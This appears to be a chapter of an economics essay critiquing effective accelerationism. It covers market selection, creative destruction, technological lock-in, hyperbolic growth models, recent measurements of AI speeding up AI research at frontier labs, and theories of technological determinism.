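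Jezos and bayeslord blame controllers for uniformity, but in this example selection also reduces variety. As the insecure maker approaches 100 percent of the market, the variance goes to zero and average growth levels off at 12 percent. A market with a clear winner becomes uniform even without a regulator, and it can improve further only if somebody tries something new.

### Do the best firms survive?

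Most evolutionary thinking in economics makes more modest claims than e/acc does. Potts (2003) warns against reading evolutionary economics as ordinary economics plus "survival of the fittest". Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, wanted to explain how markets could produce orderly results even if managers had no idea what they were doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where people will still be driving. If the petrol moves to another road, different travellers get through, although none has changed route.

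In Alchian's account, a firm survives by making a profit, which is much easier than making the largest possible profit. It only needs to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, which someone wins even if all the runners loaf.

Survivors may also just be lucky. In an example Alchian borrows from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its score is level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may likewise have no special merit, and we can't tell without knowing how many others started.

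Managers learn by copying firms that have succeeded, and sometimes they copy badly and stumble on an improvement. But small improvements don't necessarily lead to the best result. Alchian describes a nearsighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock in a pile, when it might first have to go down to reach the top of the pile.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which behave as if they were maximizing their returns will prosper, while the others will run out of money. He concluded that economists can assume firms maximize profit, whatever managers think they are doing. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes Friedman's argument in its survey of this debate.

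Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that this story lacked an equivalent of heredity. A firm that makes the right decision by accident this year has no reason to repeat it next year, so selection can't build on its success. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, credits Winter with trying to identify when selection would favour maximizers. Firms would have to keep their methods for long enough, and successful ones would have to expand.

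Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, proposed that routines play the missing role of heredity. Routines are the established ways in which a firm makes things, sets prices or runs its laboratories. Much of this know-how is unwritten, so routines tend to last and are hard to copy exactly. Firms search for better routines, especially when they are doing badly, and firms with profitable ones grow. Nelson and Winter simulated such industries on a computer. In some runs, competition favored firms that only imitated over firms that also did original research, because the imitators got the results without paying for the research.

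Later theorists found more problems. According to Blume and Easley, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that firms which maximize expected profit for their owners pay out so much in dividends that a run of bad luck can bankrupt them. The firms most likely to survive pay out less. In their own work, Blume and Easley showed that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Prices change as different firms expand, so a method that is the most profitable when few firms use it may not be when many do.

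Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can improve its chances of survival by being spiteful, giving up some of its own profit to hurt a rival more. A company that gives up $1 million in profit to cost a rival $3 million is poorer than it could have been, but it may well outlast the rival.

Selection works better among investors, at least in theory. If people are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible event, those with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley explain that this can fail when some of those claims are missing. Over-optimistic investors may then push an asset's price so high that sensible investors would rather spend their money now, which gradually reduces their influence on prices. Investors in a new technology are surely closer to this second case, since nobody sells insurance against every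 way AI might turn out.

Competition is still of some use in sorting firms, since a firm that is much worse than its rivals usually shrinks or closes. Most government departments can't be relied on to do the same when they perform badly. But e/acc's case requires competition to come closer to finding the best firms, which is considerably more than removing the worst.

### Creative destruction

Selection among existing firms can't explain where the railway or the transistor came from. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist whom Andreessen lists among his patron saints, tried to account for such inventions in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought economists paid too much attention to firms that sell the same goods and undercut one another. A small grocer has less to fear from another small grocer than from the first supermarket. Schumpeter used the phrase "creative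 destruction" for the way new products, methods and forms of organization keep wiping out old ones.

Schumpeter's theory is a better foundation for e/acc than Fisher's theorem because it centres on novelty. But he also defended temporary monopolies, which many free-market enthusiasts would dislike. He reasoned that if competitors could copy every invention at once, nobody would earn enough to pay for inventing. He also thought large companies had become the main source of progress. He compared patents and other restrictions to the brakes on a car, which allow people to drive faster than they otherwise would.

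Andreessen writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels". Schumpeter instead thought that markets keep creating monopolies and later destroying them. He also predicted that capitalism would give way to socialism, partly because big companies would turn invention into office routine. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the endless upward spiral Andreessen describes.

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to invent a new product than an outsider does. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year and could earn $120 million with a new product. Inventing it would add only $20 million a year, because the new product would replace the old one. An outsider who invented it and took over the market would gain the full $120 million a year. The monopolist may still have more money for research.

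Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned creative destruction into a mathematical model in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992). Firms pay for research, hoping to invent a better version of a product. Whoever succeeds gets a monopoly that lasts until somebody invents a better one. In the model, there can be too little innovation or too much.

Competition can produce too little research because inventors capture only part of the benefit. Customers keep some of it, and later inventors build on the idea without paying for it. Competition can also produce too much research, because inventors take business from others. Suppose a drug earns $100 million a year, and a rival brings out a very slightly better one at the same price and wins all the patients. The rival gains the $100 million a year that the original maker loses, while patients gain only the slight improvement. The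 rival might therefore spend heavily on research that is worth very little to society.

Markets therefore don't automatically produce the right amount of innovation. The evidence mostly suggests that they produce too little. Charles Jones and John Williams estimated in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998) that the best level of research spending for the United States was at least two to four times the actual level. The 2 percent estimate that Andreessen takes from Nordhaus also suggests underinvestment, because a company that keeps 2 percent of an invention's benefits won't fund one that costs 5 percent of them. These findings strengthen the case for more technology, but they also favour public support for research, which is a form of steering.

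### How much competition is best for innovation?

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2005) tested how competition affects innovation, using data on British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It treated thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition and measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Industries with moderate competition innovated more than those with very little or a great deal, a pattern known as an inverted U.

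Their explanation combines Schumpeter's argument with its opposite. When two firms are level, competition keeps their profits low, so each has a strong reason to innovate to get ahead. When one firm is far behind, fierce competition reduces what it could earn by catching up, so it may give up. As competition increases, level firms try harder to get ahead, so the industry spends more of its time with a leader and a follower. Beyond some point, the discouragement of followers outweighs the extra effort of level firms, and more competition reduces innovation.

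In 2013, Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis with American companies and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation instead of an inverted U. One possible reason is that American firms in the same industry were further apart technologically. The British result therefore shouldn't be used to decide how many AI companies a country should have, but it does make it hard to maintain that more competition always means more innovation. Patents also don't show whether an innovation is good for anyone outside the company, so a widely cited patent for a more addictive cigarette would count as a success.

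### When a worse technology wins

A further difficulty with competition between technologies is that many become more useful as more people adopt them, because engineers improve them, suppliers make parts for them and workers learn the skills they require. W. Brian Arthur studied this effect in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

A numerical example in the spirit of the paper shows how it works. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but rises by 3 for every ten people. The first user picks A, and so does everyone after that, because A is worth at least 10 and an untried B is worth 4. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it instead. The market has ended up with the worse technology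 even though each user chose sensibly.

Arthur also considered people with different tastes who arrive in random order. A few early arrivals who happen to like A can give it a lead that eventually wins over even those who would have preferred B. The outcome then depends on small accidents, and nobody can predict it from the merits of the two technologies. So even if somebody was bound to invent the typewriter, the arrangement of its keys could still have been an accident.

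The typewriter keyboard became the most famous example. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the QWERTY layout won because typists learned it and employers bought the machines that typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the speed gained by switching to Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

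Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy experiments and evidence that Dvorak had been involved in them. A more careful test for the US government in 1956 found no reason to switch. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have easily profited by retraining its typists.

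Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards, and any advantage of Dvorak's layout is probably small. Their point about easy profits also applies widely, since a company that sees a much better technology can sometimes lend it out, subsidize the first users or pay for their training. But this works only if the company can recover what it spends and somebody knows the alternative is better. The second condition can fail, as in Arthur's model, where technology B looks bad until many people have used it.

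Nuclear power is a more worrying case than keyboards. Arthur pointed to the light-water reactor, which the US Navy chose for submarines and which then dominated civilian power stations, although some engineers believed other designs might have been better. But a government made the choice that started the lock-in, so the example also counts against government steering. David called governments in this position "blind giants", because they have the most power over a technology early on, when they know the least about it. Lock-in therefore weakens the claim that the winning technology must be the best, but it doesn't show that officials would have chosen better. The more sensible response is to make switching easier. Rules that let customers keep their phone number when they change networks do this without favouring any network.

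### Variety under general rules

The best argument for letting people experiment relies on simple probability and doesn't need Fisher's theorem. Suppose nobody knows how to solve a problem, and any one approach has a 10 percent chance of working. A single official laboratory will succeed 10 percent of the time. If twenty teams try independent approaches, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. Nineteen teams may waste their money, but everybody can copy the one that succeeds.

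History supports this argument against central planning. Kay, a British economist, calls the division of Germany the largest controlled experiment in the history of the social sciences. After 40 years, the market half was far richer. But he denies that the fewest possible restrictions produce the best economy, and cites Nigeria and Haiti as counterexamples. Prospect's *Two cheers for the market* attributes the success of market economies to experiment and discovery combined with checks on rent-seeking, or getting rich by capturing wealth that others have created.

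Some rules reduce variety much more than others. If a safety law excludes two of the twenty approaches, the chance of success falls only from 88 to 85 percent. If compliance is so expensive that fifteen teams give up, it falls to 41 percent. The Notes warn that over-regulation suppresses variance, and they are right about laws that are this expensive to comply with. A fixed cost of $10 million hardly matters to a company that spends billions on training AI models, but it would put most small companies out of business, so large companies may even welcome such a rule.

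The form of a rule also matters. A law that cameras must resist hijacking lets engineers find their own solutions and rewards those who find cheap ones. If the law instead requires a particular chip in every camera, engineers have no reason to look for other solutions. Both laws reduce the variety of cameras on sale, but only the law against hijacking removes those that gained sales in ways that harmed strangers.

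Competitors can also reduce variety on their own. Alchian expected uncertain managers to imitate whoever seemed to be winning. If twenty AI companies hire the same people, read the same papers and train similar models, their attempts are not independent, and the chance that at least one succeeds may be much closer to 10 percent than to 88 percent. A government could then add variety by funding an approach that none of them is trying.

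## Is technological growth feeding on itself?

Selection explains, at most, how better methods spread. In the techno-capital machine, each round of growth is also supposed to bring on the next one faster. Andreessen cites Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns to support this claim.

One defence of Andreessen, *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, uses standard growth theory to support his claim that only technology can keep growth going. A country that only adds machines and workers runs into diminishing returns. New technology raises productivity, which raises output and eventually incomes. Most economists would agree, but this only explains how technology raises incomes. For growth to feed itself, higher incomes must also produce more technology, and enough of it to offset anything that makes progress harder.

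### Kurzweil's law

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people misjudge the future because they expect change to continue at its present pace. He wrote in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) that each stage of evolution or technology uses the more capable methods that the previous stage produced. For example, engineers use existing computers to design better ones.

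His best evidence is a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy during the twentieth century. He estimated that the number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The chart runs through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Progress in each one eventually levelled off, but by then another had taken over. He therefore expected computing to keep improving after engineers could no longer shrink the parts on a chip.

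Kurzweil extended this from computers to progress in general. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, he says that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century will contain 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. Smooth doubling gives a total closer to 15,000, while counting each whole decade at its final rate gives about 20,000. The larger problem is that nobody knows what a year of progress is. We can measure calculations per dollar, but we have no similar unit for adding the discovery of penicillin to the invention of the shipping container.

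Kurzweil also plotted milestones such as the first cells, the first tools and the printing press, and the gaps between them shrink toward the present. People remember recent events in more detail, so almost any list of milestones will show the same pattern. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that anyone drawing the same chart earlier would also have found the great acceleration just ahead.

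The computing chart is better evidence, but the acceleration it showed did not last. In *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu examined 470 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. They found that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. That is still very fast, but slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001, when he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

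Rapid invention does not necessarily make an economy grow faster. In a comment at Econlib (2005), the economist Barkley Rosser pointed out that patents had multiplied for decades while productivity growth had hardly changed. If research has decreasing returns, twice as many innovations may add no more to output than half as many did before.

### One equation, three futures

Kurzweil's law doesn't lead to a singularity in the mathematical sense. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the term refers to a point where a function breaks down, usually because it becomes infinite. Exponential growth never reaches such a point. An economy that grows exponentially, whether by 2 or 10 percent a year, has a finite size at every date. Kurzweil sometimes adds that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, but that doesn't reach infinity either.

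To reach infinity at a finite date, growth has to be hyperbolic, which means that the percentage growth rate rises fast enough with size. A single equation covers this case and the alternatives:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is the size of the economy, t is time in years, a sets the initial speed, and b is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by Y gives a percentage growth rate of aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate stays the same however large the economy becomes. A larger economy grows faster if b is positive and more slowly if b is negative. Suppose the economy starts at a size of 1 and grows 2 percent a year, so a is 0.02.

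| Feedback | Size at year 50 | Size at year 90 | Size at year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 4 | 100 | infinite |
| b = 0 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| b = −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4 |

When b is 0.5, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. The growth rate reaches 20 percent in year 90 and 200 percent in year 99. When b is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Nick Land's list of dates.

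No economy can become infinitely large, so a hyperbola that fits the past must eventually stop fitting, though it can describe real acceleration for a long time before then. The dispute is about the sign and size of b. Even with b at −0.5, the economy quadruples in a century, so someone who looked only at its size might wrongly think that growth was feeding on itself.

### A million years of data

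In *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993), Michael Kremer explained why b might have been positive for most of history. An idea can help everybody without being used up, so the number of inventors matters more than the number of ideas per person. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more food, which led to more people, who then invented more. In this model, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

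Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back a million years. Until recently, the growth rate rose roughly in line with population, by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. He also compared places that lost contact with each other when the seas rose at the end of the ice age. By 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. The few people on tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order fits his theory, but he compared only five places, and other differences, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate, may also explain it.

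In a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve, a hyperbola, to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), instead described history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. The world economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting, every 900 years or so under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. In his account, b is close to zero within each period, until something unusual moves the economy to a faster growth rate. He tentatively suggested that another jump within a century could bring a doubling time measured in days.

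David Roodman revisited hyperbolic growth with better statistics in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His model includes random shocks, so unexpectedly fast growth in one century can also speed up growth in the next. Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, he put b at about 0.55, and the model's median date for infinite output was 2047. He took this as a sign that the system was unstable, not as a forecast, and pointed out that running out of natural resources could turn an explosion into a collapse.

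These studies depend heavily on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the earliest population estimates are little more than guesses, and that a few separate jumps may explain the record as well as continuous acceleration does. Hanson took his output figures from J. Bradford DeLong, who started from Kremer's population estimates and inferred many early incomes from population growth rates. The population and output series are therefore not independent tests of whether growth was hyperbolic.

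The data are much better for the past two centuries, and they show growth accelerating enormously and then slowing. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. World output grew about 5 percent a year in the 1960s and about 3 percent in the 2010s, although the economy had grown roughly sixfold in between. If b had been 0.55 over that period, output growth would have risen to about 13 percent a year.

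Kremer's model suggests a reason. In the loop it describes, better technology supported more people, who then invented more technology, but people in rich countries have fewer children. Once higher output stops adding people, the number of inventors no longer grows automatically.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Governments and companies partly made up for this by moving more of the population into research. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones used that increase to test the leading growth theories of the day, which implied that doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million by the late 1980s, but growth had not sped up. Jones concluded that past discoveries don't make new ones easier by enough for a fixed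 number of researchers to sustain growth. He argued that growth would keep slowing unless the number of researchers grew steadily.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of people working to improve it. The density of transistors on computer chips, Kurzweil's favourite example, kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips had fallen almost 7 percent a year. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen to about a fortieth of its former level.

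A smooth exponential curve can hide a lot of extra effort. Part of the fall in research productivity does depend on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the transistors on an Intel chip meant adding about 2,300 in 1971 and more than a billion by 2014. Measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher was achieving far more than before. But economic growth is also measured in percentages, so they are the right units for deciding whether b is positive.

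The same study also estimated how quickly progress gets harder. Research productivity falls in proportion to A^−β, where A is a technology's level and β is the rate at which the difficulty rises. For chips, the study estimated β at only 0.2, so each doubling in quality reduced research productivity by about 13 percent. For the economy as a whole, β was about 3.1, so doubling the economy's productivity reduced what each researcher could add by almost 90 percent. Chips needed so many more researchers because they had doubled in quality more than 20 times.

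### When the researchers are software

AI could restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke. A company can't hire more geniuses than there are, but it can use its profits to buy more chips and run more copies of a model. If these copies do research, higher output again pays for more inventors, without the 20-year wait for children to grow up.

The loop might work even on a fixed number of chips. Suppose better software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, all as capable as before. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, while each researcher's productivity falls as A^−β. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(1−β), so b is 1 − β. If software resembled chips, b would be 0.8 and progress would accelerate sharply. If it resembled the whole economy, b would be −2.1 and progress would slow even with AI doing all the work. Researchers who duplicate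 each other's work would reduce b further.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that fully automating research could in theory lead to explosive growth, but might not if some essential task resisted improvement. In their view, growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Suppose research consists of ten tasks that take a month each, and AI does nine of them instantly. Research then goes ten times faster, but improving the AI further adds no speed until it can do the tenth task.

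The bottleneck in AI research may be waiting for experiments. A new training method can work well on a small model and fail on a large one, and large tests take up scarce chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In one version of their analysis, researchers could easily substitute for computing power. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models, the two were complements, so extra researchers would soon run short of chips to test their ideas on. Whitfill and Wu could not tell from the data which version was right.

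The research group Epoch AI built a larger model called GATE in 2025. It links investment in chips and software to the share of human tasks that AI can do, and feeds the resulting growth back into investment. Many of its scenarios show growth far faster than any in history. The results depend heavily on how much computing power it takes to automate each further share of human work, which nobody has been able to measure. GATE is therefore more useful for seeing how the assumptions interact than for predicting when such growth would occur.

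A feedback loop inside AI companies could also run for years before it reached the rest of the economy. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes judging AI's effects by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. She asks how many years' worth of progress, at the old pace, these fields would make each year if AI did all their intellectual work. People who agree on when such an AI will arrive can give very different answers, because chemistry experiments take time and factories take even longer to build.

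### Measuring the loop in 2026

Showing that b is positive requires evidence that AI's improvement speeds up as AI gets better, and that the better AI causes the speedup. Evidence that AI is improving quickly isn't enough.

The rapid fall in AI costs doesn't pass this test. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A steady 13-fold fall is exponential, which corresponds to b = 0 with a very large a. Some of the fall also comes from cheaper hardware and competition among sellers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both influences and estimated that better algorithms account for a roughly threefold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates,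 and all three imply that the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

Epoch AI ran a more direct test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to part of the data on four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the rest. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause appeared to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented such models without help from AI, so the acceleration may not be a case of technology feeding on itself.

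Evidence on whether AI is helping to build its successors has to come from inside the companies that develop it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a way for the public to track how much of the next AI system the current one is building. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and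 none of it was fully autonomous.

The rise is very steep, though a company's own model is not ideal for measuring how useful it is. But the share of work Claude does doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come from tasks that people and Claude do together.

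Code output is also an uncertain guide to productivity. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that even on cautious assumptions, this increase should make a researcher more than twice as productive if each line is as good as before. Some colleagues at METR disagreed with this reasoning.

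The most thorough investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined internal data for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main calculation, in which scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

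METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it and saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence that matters most for what happens next.

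### A step or a spiral?

A company that doubles its speed once and stays there has raised a but not b. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this happened at Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, roughly doubled its rate of progress in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training methods a year later. Progress in the most advanced models overall has not sped up twice.

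The public benchmark scores alone can't rule out this serious alternative to METR's explanation. METR also saw evidence beyond those scores. Its staff agreed that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but they attributed most of the more recent acceleration to AI.

The two readings lead to very different forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. For example, a year at double speed produces two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If that progress doubles the speed again, the next two years' worth take six months, the following two take three months, and progress becomes infinite within another year. If the speed stays at double, that additional year produces only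 two more years' worth of progress.

At first, OpenAI's figures on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, look more like a spiral. In November 2026 the company published how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. It measured this by loss, which is lower when a model predicts better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

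But much of this also has an ordinary explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. Such a backlog can produce a few months of very fast progress without any help from AI before it runs out.

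Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own falling loss curve in December and explained that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The general capability indexes don't show the sharp break seen in OpenAI's loss data. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggested that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers, but they offered this only as a hypothesis.

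Money provides another possible loop, the one closest to Andreessen's spiral. Better models attract customers and investors, who pay for more chips, which help train better models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending has been growing fourfold a year. The quarterly figure amounts to nearly $40 billion a year, and four more years of fourfold growth would raise that to about $10 trillion, close to a tenth of world output. Spending can't keep growing that fast for long unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

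### How soon, if at all

In November 2026, informed people's forecasts based on this evidence still differed by more than a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is progress in mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI is strongest where it can check its answers, and Patel argues that this is largely true of AI research, since researchers can test whether a new training method produces a better model.

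The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because companies want methods that work, whether or not they are profound. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, combined ideas that researchers already had, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas thinks they could have combined them two years earlier. If much of the remaining progress also comes from combining existing ideas, a huge number of tireless, well-read AI systems could make it quickly.

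Patel then hosted a conversation between Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who had helped build GATE, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagree mainly about whether software can improve itself on a fixed stock of chips long enough to compress perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, while Erdil's median date is 2040.

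Erdil's caution seems closer to what the evidence supports. The data show that AI now speeds up AI research, which was much less clear a year earlier. This makes a positive b more plausible within the AI companies, but the data cover too short a time to show whether each speed-up causes another. Results from AI research may also be weak evidence about other jobs. Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Even so, 2040 is soon by the standards of economic history, and a 10 percent chance of an explosion within three years is not small.

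### Faster toward what?

Even if all of this turned out in Kurzweil's favour, it would establish only that growth accelerates, not that nobody can direct the process or that the process is good. Y in the equation is a total, so an economy that doubles its output of medicines and one that doubles its output of weapons can have the same b. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released their companies' loss curves to discuss how developers might pace AI, so they evidently don't regard acceleration as a reason to give up on control.

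Strong feedback would make early decisions matter more. If a rule reduces a by a tenth, from 0.02 to 0.018, in the economy with b at 0.5, the date at which output becomes infinite moves from year 100 to year 111. In year 99, the economy without the rule is 10,000 times its original size, while the one with the rule is only 84 times. With b at zero, the same rule would leave the economy just 18 percent smaller in that year. An accelerationist can cite the lost output as a reason not to adopt the rule, but someone worried about where growth leads can reply that it provides 11 extra years and at first lowers growth from 2 percent to 1.8.

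## Is the course of technology already fixed?

An early rule can delay an accelerating economy by years only if people can adopt it and keep it in force, which they can't do if nobody can stop the techno-capital machine. The claim that nobody can stop it is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Effective accelerationists present this idea as good news, but some of the best-known writers who developed it thought they were describing a danger.

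### Technology out of control

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul published the gloomiest version of this view in 1954, in a book known in English as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean every method people use to get results as efficiently as possible, including bureaucracy and advertising as well as machines. Ellul argued that once engineers can measure that one method works better than another, nobody really chooses between them. Each technique also creates problems that require more techniques, as cars require traffic lights. He concluded that technique had become autonomous.

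The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* argues that Ellul's work as a whole carries a message of freedom and hope, and that the common reading of him as a prophet of doom is unjust. In his foreword to the American edition, Ellul explained that the trends he described would become inevitable if people gave up responsibility for their values.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked a narrower question, whether inventions have to come in a particular order. He answered that production technology follows one main sequence, in which the steam mill must come after the hand mill. As evidence, he pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead, and that experts can roughly predict its development. He argued that the sequence exists partly because inventions depend on the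 skills available to build them. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one wasn't possible until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

Heilbroner then qualified this a good deal. How much a society invents, and in which fields, depends partly on what it rewards. Manufacturers in France and then England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system took hold in America, where it had government support and labour was expensive. He thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which markets had unleashed technical change while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". On this account, better institutions could restore control.

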